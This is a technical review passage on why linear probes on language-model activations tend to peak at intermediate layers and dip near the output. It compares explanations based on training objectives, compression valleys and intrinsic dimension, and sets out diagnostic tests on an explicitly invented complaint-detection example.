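### Cases that test the explanation

If late layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token, a property that determines the next token should remain decodable through the last layer. Voita and colleagues estimated that information about the next token increased with depth, which is consistent with this prediction. Kazei's results for refusal probes are only partly consistent with it, because the probes peaked in the last block of two models but not of Gemma 2 2B.

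Lad and colleagues tested a simpler property of the next token, whether it ends in "-ing". They gave the model 24 tokens of context and trained probes on the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons, first one at a time and then in groups. Groups predicted the ending better than any single neuron, and some were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. The neurons most closely involved in the output therefore carry information about a property that the output depends on. But the experiment doesn't compare layers, so it can't show whether probe performance for "-ing" would dip from one layer to another.

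Contrastive sentence encoders offer a different test of this explanation. Their training brings the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, so their last layer should represent meaning well. Batra and colleagues found a median peak at 92% depth in one group of these models, compared with 73% for other encoders. But with mean pooling, classification curves for two sentence encoders built on T5 had a median peak at only 8% depth.

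The size of the drop at the last layer fits the explanation better than the position of the peak does. In those two sentence encoders, the last layer was 9.3 points below the best one on average, compared with 29.5 points in the T5 models trained to restore deleted text. Contrastive training may have prevented much of the drop without making the last layer the best. The two groups also differ in their other training, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than measurements of a single model before and after contrastive training would be.

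Masked models should differ from next-token models because they predict the token at the same position. Information about a word's identity should therefore return near the top, while information about its context may not. Voita and colleagues found that, in their small masked model, word identity recovered in the top two layers and grammatical role became less important in the higher ones. This explanation also fits the middle-layer peaks for grammar in BERT, but it fits less well with RoBERTa, where declining information about word identity seemed to account for much of the late drop in part-of-speech scores.

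Batra and colleagues found a median peak depth of 73% for encoders and 54% for decoders, but they evaluated the decoders only on multiple-choice tests, so these figures can't establish how masked and next-token models differ. They also say that their training categories are descriptive, not causal.

The large dip in T5 is the hardest result to reconcile with this explanation. T5's encoder passes its last layer to a decoder, much as a translation encoder does, and the translation encoder's probe curve kept rising in the 2018 comparison. If the T5 probes were trained on the encoder's layers, the explanation therefore predicts at most a small dip. Restoring deleted text may require less from the encoder than translating a whole sentence, in which case training would do less to preserve information about meaning. The late probes could also have been underfitted if the scale of the vectors changed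 between layers, because Batra and colleagues used the same learning rate at every layer and stopped after at most 20 passes over the data.

For large language models, the evidence that the training objective causes the drop in probe performance after the middle layers is still mostly correlational. Voita and colleagues compared different objectives without training probes. The fine-tuning experiments did use probes, but they studied images and changed the data along with the labels. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the objective by training language models that differ only in their objective, using the same text for each, and fitting the same probes at every layer.

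## The explanation from the geometry of representations

The training objective gives a reason for probe scores to fall in the late layers, but the geometry of the vectors might explain both that fall and the earlier rise. In the middle layers of many language models, a prompt's token vectors concentrate in a few directions, a pattern called a compression valley. These layers often overlap with the ones where probes do best, and some researchers think compression helps by removing detail the probe doesn't need.

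### Entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension

Stack the vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to the total squared length of the rows, so dividing each square by that total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to 1. Matrix entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

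Two equal singular values give an entropy of 1 bit. If the values are 3 and 1, their squares make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the total, and the entropy is 0.47 bits because most of the squared length lies along one direction.

Effective rank converts entropy into a number of directions by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. Studies define it differently. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, uses squared singular values after subtracting the average token vector. For singular values of 3 and 1, the squared values have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 1.38. Batra and colleagues use unsquared values, whose shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give 1.75. Squaring makes the shares more unequal, so the squared version is never larger. Skean and colleagues state the reverse inequality, which is false for this example.

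Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the data, even if the data curve through many dimensions. Points spaced evenly around a circle have two equal singular values and an effective rank of 2, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, since a single angle locates each point. One common estimate uses the distances T₁ to Tₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

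dimension ≈ 1 / average of ln(Tₖ / Tⱼ), for j from 1 to k − 1

If a point's neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 1. If they are at 1, 1.41 and 2, it is about 2. Single estimates are noisy, so experimenters average them over many points.

All three measures depend on what the rows represent. Skean and colleagues distinguish prompt entropy, where each row represents one token of a single text, from dataset entropy, where each row is the average vector of one of many texts. The compression valley is a dip in prompt entropy.

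### The argument that compression helps

Skean and colleagues argue that intermediate layers do well because they compress the input enough to discard much of the low-level noise in early layers, while keeping the information that tasks need. In Pythia, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers. The dip deepens during training and with model size, at least between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. In the 410-million-parameter model, entropy and several other geometric measures were strongly related to average task performance across layers. But two quantities that change smoothly with depth will often be related, even if neither affects the other.

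Compression doesn't automatically help a linear probe. In the example with singular values of 3 and 1, dividing the smaller value by ten lowers the entropy from 0.47 to 0.01 bits, but an unpenalised probe can undo this with a larger weight. Compression can help if it removes noise that a probe would otherwise overfit, but it can also remove information about the label. Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it is calculated without the labels.

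Skean and colleagues' comparisons also show that a middle-layer advantage doesn't require the valley in prompt entropy. BERT keeps high prompt entropy throughout, and Mamba's changes much less with depth than Pythia's. Yet in both BERT and Mamba, intermediate layers outperformed the last one on the text-embedding tasks. In two versions of Llama 3 8B with further training for text embedding, prompt entropy rose in the one trained without labels and fell in the one that also had supervised training.

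### How one long vector creates the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the valley to massive activations, which can make the first token's vector far longer than the others. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total of squared projections that the rows have onto any single direction. Projecting every row onto the first token's direction therefore gives a lower bound:

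σ₁² ≥ M + sum of (squared length of token i × cos²θᵢ) = M + αR

Here θᵢ is the angle between token i and the first token, and α is the average of cos²θᵢ, weighted by squared length. It is 0 if the other tokens are all perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Since the squared singular values sum to M + R, the top direction's share is at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

If M is 99 times R and α is 0, one direction holds at least 99% of the total. In a 100-token prompt where the other 99 vectors are equally long, M is 99 times R when the first vector is 99 times as long as each of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector jumped by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the models they studied, so the bound is often tight in the middle layers.

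They also derive an upper limit on entropy from the top share. With 100 tokens and a top share of 99%, entropy is at most 0.15 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.64 bits when every direction has an equal share.

The theorem explains the low entropy, but it doesn't show that the other tokens have become simpler. Suppose those 99 vectors are all perpendicular to each other. The full matrix has an entropy of 0.15 bits, but deleting the first row raises it to 6.63 bits, the maximum for 99 vectors, so the apparent compression comes entirely from the first token.

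The evidence that massive activations cause the valley is strong. Across six models running on 7,500 school maths problems, changes in the length of the first token's vector from layer to layer had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the first layer's feedforward output in Llama 3 8B, for the first token only. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others.

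The ablation also removed the model's attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning. The share of such heads fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in more than one stage, and the valley disappeared only when the ablation covered every stage. Some models kept their sinks after losing the valley, so massive activations are linked more consistently to compression than to sinks.

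Entropy, vector length and attention don't show whether a probe would do worse without the valley. The ablation therefore supports the claim that massive activations cause compression, but leaves open whether compression causes the peak in probe performance.

### Three proposed phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these findings to divide the network into three phases.

| Phase | Relative depth | First token's vector | Attention | Proposed role |
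|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Similar in length to the others | Spread over many tokens | Gather context |
| Compress | 20–85% | Far longer than the others | Mostly on the first token | Limit mixing and keep high-level content |
| Refine | 85–100% | Closer in length to the others | On the same token, the previous one or a few others | Prepare the next-token prediction |

The phase boundaries vary, and the mixing phase lasts only one layer in some models. In the last phase, the valley ends mainly because the other tokens' vectors grow longer. The ratio of the first token's vector length to theirs falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10, which removes the mathematical reason for low entropy. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance in length by starting with long vectors for all tokens and shortening every one except the first.

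On this account, classification and similarity tasks do best in the compression phase, where a few directions hold the main content, while text generation needs the refinement phase. Attention sinks could also help by keeping repeated averaging from making the token vectors too similar. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the other tokens, because the first token's contribution to the attention output is close to zero.

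The overlap between the compression phase and the best probe layers is fairly weak evidence, because the phase covers 65% of the network and a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times in three. In Llama 3 8B, the first token has a very large activation at almost every layer. A compression phase that long can't explain why one layer within it is better than another.

### Whether the valley and the peak coincide

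Rizwan and colleagues found the opposite of what the compression account predicts. Task performance dropped between 40% and 60% depth, where entropy reached its minimum and began to rise. The best scores came in later layers. They argue that re-expansion does more than compression to organise meaning.

The results for one of their models, KaLM, also count against a purely entropy-based explanation of that drop. KaLM, an embedding model built on Gemma 3 12B, uses bidirectional attention, and its entropy stays roughly constant with depth. Rizwan and colleagues still report a similar weak region in its middle layers. Low entropy therefore doesn't seem necessary for poor performance there, and BERT and Mamba suggest that it isn't necessary for good performance either.

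Eliasof measured the effective rank of single prompts in 14 decoder models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Every model had a low-rank bottleneck partway through the network, followed by a recovery. In Qwen2.5 7B, the bottleneck was near 11% depth, but the accuracy of the model's answers peaked near 74%. However, Eliasof scored the answers using the probabilities of their text, not a trained probe. Under the three-phase account, the model's own predictions should improve late, so the gap counts more against treating the bottleneck as the best layer for every purpose than against the three phases themselves.

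The bottleneck's position also changes too little to explain the variety of layer curves. When Eliasof rewrote the prompts or changed the order of the options, the bottleneck moved by at most one sampled depth. Replacing the options with placeholder text left the compression in place but weakened the later interactions between options. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations appear at the same layer in a given model whatever the input. The best probe layer, however, varies by task within one model, as Odonnat and colleagues found for sentiment and topic. A bottleneck at a fixed depth could contribute to all of these curves, but something that depends on the label must explain the differences between them.

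Eliasof's interventions support the idea that compressed layers retain useful information. Eliasof replaced one answer option with another of the same length and copied only the new option's internal states into the original run at the bottleneck. The new option became the model's top choice in about one in ten examples, so the compressed states still distinguish between options in a way that later layers can use.

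### Tokens in one prompt and vectors across prompts

The theorem compares tokens within a prompt, while a probe compares vectors from different prompts. Prompts usually begin with the same special marker, and because attention in decoders runs only backwards, the marker's vector is identical in every prompt. That vector can account for 99% of the squared length within each prompt without helping a probe identify the favourable reviews. Under last-token pooling, it isn't part of the probe's input, and under mean pooling, its contribution to the average depends only on the length of the text.

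Skean and colleagues offer a theorem that very low prompt entropy limits dataset entropy and makes different texts harder to separate. The theorem would imply that heavy compression is harmful, but it assumes that all token vectors have the same length, which rules out massive activations. Its proof also omits the division by the total in the entropy formula. With that division, the two extreme cases in the proof have the same dataset entropy, because in each case the texts' average vectors have equal lengths and random directions.

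The middle-layer advantage also persisted when Odonnat and colleagues left the special opening marker out of their averages. The residual stream at 60% depth beat the last layer in five of the six Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Qwen3 is a less useful test because it has no opening marker, so its first ordinary token, which may have a massive activation, stays in the average.

Normalised vectors provide a further check because no token can dominate them through length alone. In a 100-token prompt with vectors of equal length, the theorem guarantees the top direction only 1% of the total if α is 0, instead of 99%. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within each layer and found only mild compression before the module outputs join the residual stream, including after the normalisation that precedes attention. Odonnat and colleagues probed vectors taken after a similar normalisation,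 and the probes still did best at intermediate layers. The advantage of these layers therefore doesn't seem to require the probed vectors to be strongly compressed.

These results are evidence against the first token directly affecting the probe. Massive activations could still affect the probe indirectly by creating attention sinks, which change how much the other tokens mix in the middle layers. Excluding the first token from the average doesn't undo that change.

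### When intrinsic dimension peaks

A rival account links useful middle layers to expansion instead of compression. Emily Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a phase partway through a language model in which intrinsic dimension peaks as the model forms abstract representations. This peak can occur even where prompt entropy dips. For example, adding one very distant point to a cloud of 100 sharply lowers the cloud's entropy but hardly changes its average intrinsic dimension, because the other points keep nearly the same neighbours.

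Studies disagree about how intrinsic dimension changes across layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reviews earlier work on image classifiers and large transformers in which it rises and then falls. But the paper reports an "hourglass" pattern, which suggests a narrow middle, in six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Intrinsic dimension in these models was 1% to 3% of the number of dimensions in the vectors. The estimates may differ partly because the studies used different models and collections of points.

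Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between intrinsic dimension and probe scores in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on the last token's vector in 11 decoder models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. Intrinsic dimension typically peaked at 10% to 20% depth and then fell, from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the best probe layer. In the eight models with at least 1 billion parameters, the best layer was 46% to 75% of the way through the model. Probes on the three GPT-2 models did best at the final layer.

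Lower dimension was associated with higher AUROC, but the correlation was only −0.43, so dimension accounts for 18% of the variation in AUROC. Some of this correlation may reflect depth, since dimension and AUROC both change from layer to layer. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction of the class difference matters more than the number of dimensions. For example, ten dimensions that include the difference between correct and incorrect answers are more useful to a probe than five dimensions that leave it out.

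A late expansion in intrinsic dimension does not always improve probe performance. In Mistral 7B, intrinsic dimension grew from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in layers 30 to 32, but the best probe layer was 23, before the expansion began. A rule that always selects the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension would therefore miss the best layer in this model. Cho and colleagues suggest that the expansion prepares the vectors for choosing among vocabulary tokens, which fits the idea that late layers serve next-token prediction.

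Cho and colleagues also used the labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness, then varied how many of them the probe could use. In every model, performance peaked with between two and eight directions. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. Extra directions can therefore worsen a probe trained on limited data, which gives some support to the idea that discarding detail helps. But the experimenter can discard those directions at any layer, so the model doesn't need to have compressed its vectors at that layer for the probe to benefit.

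### Predicting the best layer from geometry

If geometry explains the peak, it should help predict the best layer without labels. Batra and colleagues tested this with the Stable Geometry Index, the formula that picks a layer from its unlabelled vectors. The rows of their matrix are texts, not the tokens of one prompt. For each layer, the index adds four terms:

- **Capacity:** a high effective rank raises the score.
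- **Residual:** singular values that depart from a simple power law raise it.
- **Stability:** a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values raises it, as does a high intrinsic dimension.
- **Depth:** layers near 80% depth get a bonus, whatever their geometry.

The table compares ways of choosing a layer across 383 combinations of encoder, dataset and pooling rule. The gain is measured in points over the last layer, and the final column shows how often the chosen layer was among the three best.

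| Rule for choosing the layer | Average gain | Among the three best |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, chosen with labels | 3.00 | 100% |
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 51.7% |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 | 42.8% |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 38.9% |
| Entropy alone | −0.29 | 39.7% |
| Intrinsic dimension alone | −0.90 | 34.7% |

The index recovered 40% of the possible gain, so a layer's geometry contains some information about its usefulness. But choosing a layer by entropy or intrinsic dimension alone was worse than always taking the last layer. Part of the index's success comes from the depth bonus. Without it, the gain fell to 0.73 points, or 24% of what was possible.

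The index gives higher scores to layers whose vectors spread over many directions, which is the opposite of what a simple compression account would predict. Removing the effective-rank term reduced the gain to zero. The middle layers can still have low prompt entropy, because texts can differ from one another in many directions even when one long vector dominates each text. For choosing a layer to probe, the evidence suggests that spread across texts is a better guide than compression within each text.

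The result is much weaker for decoders, where the valley is clearest. The index gained only 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points on them, but their multiple-choice curves were nearly flat, so there was little to predict. On Qwen3.5 4B, a larger decoder, the index gained 0.89 points and missed another 2.90, though that comparison covers only six cases.

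## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A misplaced threshold, poor scaling, a nonlinear rewriting, a move to other tokens and the training objective can all produce the same late-layer dip. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes only one part of the setup.

| Suspected cause | Change | Prediction if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moved | Refit only the threshold | AUROC never fell, and F1 returns to its peak |
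| Scale or penalty | Standardise each layer and retune the penalty | AUROC and F1 both return |
| Nonlinear rewriting | Train a small neural network as the probe | The late layer gains more than the peak layer, and more than on control labels |
| The signal moved to other tokens | Use another pooling rule | At least one rule restores the late score |
| One long vector dominates the average | Drop that token, or normalise every vector before averaging | The late score returns under mean pooling |
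| The training objective | Fine-tune the model on the property | The dip disappears, but it stays after more next-token training on the same texts |
| The information is gone | All of the above, except fine-tuning | Nothing restores the score |

The experimenter also has to make each change at the peak layer, because a change that raises both scores equally does not explain the dip. More than one explanation could be right about the same curve. For example, pooling concerns where the information is, while the training objective concerns why it is there.

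### An invented curve, tested in order of cost

Suppose a 32-layer language model processes a test set of 2,000 customer messages. Of these, 400 are complaints, 320 direct and 80 sarcastic. The experimenter trains logistic probes on the last token's vector to detect complaints. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 18 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 172 | 327 | 199 |
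| False positives | 75 | 46 | 13 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Between layers 18 and 32, precision rises and recall falls, as they would under a stricter threshold, but AUROC falls too.

With 400 complaints, recall has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so a 32-point fall is too large to be sampling noise. Smaller gaps need a rule for deciding whether they are real. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares probes on attention and feedforward outputs at each layer, and counts a difference in AUROC as real only if it exceeds both 0.03 and twice its standard deviation across five cross-validation seeds. Those seeds reshuffle the same examples, so the standard deviation leaves out variation due to which examples are in the dataset. Resampling the test messages and scoring both layers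 on each resample also accounts for this variation.

Refitting the threshold is the easiest test to run because it needs only saved scores. The experimenter can choose the threshold on validation data or, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), on the held-out scores from cross-validation. In the example, F1 at layer 32 rises from 0.65 to 0.74 and F1 at layer 18 stays at 0.85. The threshold therefore explains a little under half of the gap between the two layers.

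Real models show this problem too. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) tested two ways of reading predictions from the layers of TabPFNv2 and five other transformers for tables. One was the logit lens, which here uses each model's own output module, and the other used output modules trained separately for each layer. From the middle layers on, the logit lens matched the trained modules on AUROC, but its balanced accuracy stayed well below theirs.

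A refitted threshold can also look more useful than it is. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether the part of a video seen so far contains enough evidence to answer a question. In seven settings where the base rate had changed, keeping the old threshold lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, and refitting it on eight labelled videos recovered 93% of the loss. Even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The probe still ranked the videos better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76.

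The validation data also have to resemble the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

### Listing the missed positives

With both layers at their best thresholds, the experimenter can compare which complaints each probe finds.

| | Direct complaints | Sarcastic complaints |
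|---|---|---|
| Found at both layers | 257 | 6 |
| Missed only at layer 32 | 12 | 61 |
| Missed only at layer 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Missed at both layers | 39 | 12 |

Sarcastic messages are 20% of the complaints but 61 of the 73 that only layer 32 misses. Recall for sarcastic complaints falls from 84% to 9% at layer 32, while recall for direct complaints is 84% at both layers. The other 12 misses are direct complaints and reflect ordinary disagreement between the layers, since layer 32 also finds 12 direct complaints that the other layer misses.

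The order of the tests matters because, at its original threshold, the layer 32 probe missed 122 direct complaints, which would have outnumbered the sarcastic ones on the list.

The experimenter doesn't need subgroup labels in advance, since reading 73 messages takes a few minutes. But any 73 messages will have something in common, so a pattern found this way needs checking on new messages. Reading the original 73 may also expose wrong labels, which can matter more than the choice of layer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes to predict how a model would react to an error planted in its written reasoning. Their first labels came from keyword rules and partly reflected the kind of error planted. When a language model relabelled the examples, the probes' accuracy on the same internal states fell from 99.9% to 75.0%.

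### Refitting the probe and retraining the model

The remaining tests require new probes or a new model. The experimenter refits the threshold each time. The first four columns of figures are for layer 32.

| Change | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | F1 at layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the threshold only | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Standardise and retune the penalty | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
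| Use a neural network probe | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Use mean pooling | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tune the model on complaints | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Continue next-token training | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Standardising the saved vectors and retuning the penalty does not raise the best F1, but with the new penalty the default threshold of 0.5 already gives an F1 of 0.73. This suggests that the threshold was wrong before because the old penalty was too strong. A strong penalty shrinks the weights, which pulls every predicted probability towards the base rate of 20%, so too few messages reach 0.5.

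A neural network probe can use the same saved vectors, though it needs more tuning. Here it does almost no better than a linear probe. Aiersilan got a similar result on real data, with linear and nonlinear probes within 0.01 AUROC of each other in all 12 pairings of model and dataset. A nonlinear advantage explains a dip only if the advantage is larger after the peak. Jia and Mu found such an advantage when predicting whether a planted error would lead to a wrong answer, but it was in layers 10 to 30 of a 42-layer model. Those are mostly middle layers, so the result isn't evidence of rewriting in the late layers.

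Testing another pooling rule requires running the model again unless the experimenter saved every token's vector. At 200 tokens a message, saving them all for one layer of a 4,096-dimensional model takes 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 16 megabytes for one vector per message. Mean pooling raises F1 at layer 32 to 0.83 and AUROC to 0.97, so the sarcasm signal was still in the last layer, but at other positions. The remaining gap of 0.02 in F1 is about the size of the sampling error.

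*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a curve that calls for this test. Its last-token probes distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and in five of six models they perform best between the middle and final layers. In Nemotron3-49B they work only in the first few layers and are near chance after that. For that model, the paper therefore adds a score averaged over all prompt tokens.

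Fine-tuning takes the most compute. For each dataset in their before-and-after comparison, Odonnat and colleagues tried four learning rates and three random seeds, with up to 10,000 training steps per run. In the invented example, training on complaint labels makes the last layer the best. The same amount of next-token training on the same messages does not remove the dip, so unfamiliar text was not the cause. These results support the training-objective explanation, because the last token keeps the signal once the model's output depends on it. They can't show that the original model had the information, since fine-tuning can create it.

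If mean pooling had also failed, information loss would have been the remaining hypothesis, but the tests would not have proved it. A stronger probe, or one trained on more examples or a different combination of tokens, might still have identified the sarcastic complaints.

### Testing a probe on another layer

Cross-layer transfer tests whether a probe trained at one layer works at another. The experimenter freezes the weights, bias and standardisation from layer i and applies them to the vectors from layer j. Doing this for every pair of 32 layers gives a grid of 1,024 scores, whose diagonal is the ordinary layer curve. The experimenter then compares each score with that of layer j's own probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes the same comparison between models, with the target model's own probe as the ceiling.

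Another test applies the peak layer's probe to the last layer and compares it with the last layer's own probe. If the transferred probe does better, the last layer's own probe was badly fitted, because training could have given it the same weights. If the transferred probe fails but the last layer's own probe works, the information is still there along a different direction. If both fail, the last layer may have lost the information, but the other tests still apply.

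Balef and colleagues ran this test on their six tabular models, using 49 datasets with two classes. Probes generally worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it. For example, an early layer might hold (y + noise, 0) and a later one (y + noise, y), where y is the label. A probe trained on the early layer reads the first number, so it still works on the later layer. A probe trained on the later layer relies on the second number, which is always 0 in the early layer. Balef and colleagues conclude from this asymmetry that each layer adds features while keeping earlier ones. The asymmetry also appeared in tasks with more than two classes and, with a different kind of probe, in tasks that predict a number.

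The result is weak evidence about late-layer dips in language models. The tabular models are encoders, and the probe predicts the same label that the model has to predict, so their late layers should retain it. The published grids are also averages over many datasets, which could hide a dataset with the opposite pattern.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern in Gemma 3 27B, using probes trained to predict how strongly the model prefers one task to another. The correlation with measured preferences peaked at 0.84 around layer 29, stayed high from layer 26 to layer 35 and then declined slowly. Probes from about layer 26 onwards worked on one another's layers, but probes from early layers transferred poorly to late layers. Since the direction is fairly stable after layer 26, a change of direction is unlikely to explain the slow decline.

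Comparing the probes' predictions is safer than comparing the angles between their weights. If two dimensions both equal y, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give identical predictions. In the same Gemma model, probes trained while the model played different characters had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, yet each predicted the other characters' preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44.

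A probe can also fail to transfer between models when the information is still present. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between language models and their further-trained versions. At the last prompt position, the transferred probes lost more accuracy in deeper layers, although probes trained on each version could still read the information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose vectors have the same number of dimensions. The transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.97 for probes trained and tested on the same model. When the probes instead used each vector's position relative to 300 anchor examples, the average AUROC after transfer rose to 0.94.

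Differences in vector length between layers can also make a probe transfer poorly. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracted each layer's average vector before comparing layers, because the vectors grow longer with depth. A bias fitted to short vectors can put the threshold in the wrong place for long ones, so AUROC is the better score for a transfer grid.

### What precision and recall cannot decide

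Different causes can produce the same precision and recall. At its best threshold, the layer 32 probe finds 276 complaints, with 71 false positives. It could have produced the same counts if every complaint, direct or sarcastic, had moved slightly closer to the other messages. But AUROC would then have been about 0.94 instead of 0.89, and recall would have been 69% in both groups.

Even recall by subgroup can't explain why the probe no longer detects the sarcastic complaints. The counts would be the same whether the model had erased the signal, moved it to other tokens or rewritten it nonlinearly. Precision can also mislead. It falls from 0.85 at layer 18 to 0.80 at layer 32, although the other messages are no harder to reject, because the threshold that maximises F1 is lower at layer 32 and the probe wrongly flags more of them as complaints.

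### What to report for each layer

A reader can check most of these explanations if the experimenter publishes the following for every layer:

- **The four counts** in the confusion matrix, which give precision, recall, F1 and the base rate.
- **The threshold** and the rule that set it. If the rule is the default of 0.5, F1 after refitting on validation data should go beside it.
- **AUROC**, from the same scores.
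- **An interval** for F1 and AUROC from resampling the test examples.
- **Recall for each known subgroup**, with the number of positives in it.

The number of positives matters even for metrics that correct for the base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) simulates a version of F1 that rescales the false positives to a fixed base rate, and finds that this score still varies widely when there are few positives.

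Some details need stating only once per curve: the pooling rule, the point in each layer that the vectors come from, the standardisation, the range of penalties, the score of a prompt-only baseline and the method for choosing the best layer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) shows why the method for choosing the layer matters. Choosing among 32 layers by accuracy on held-out validation data gave a stable band in the middle of the network, but using a single set of factual questions, where accuracy was only 28% to 46%, gave noisy results between layers 9 and 13.
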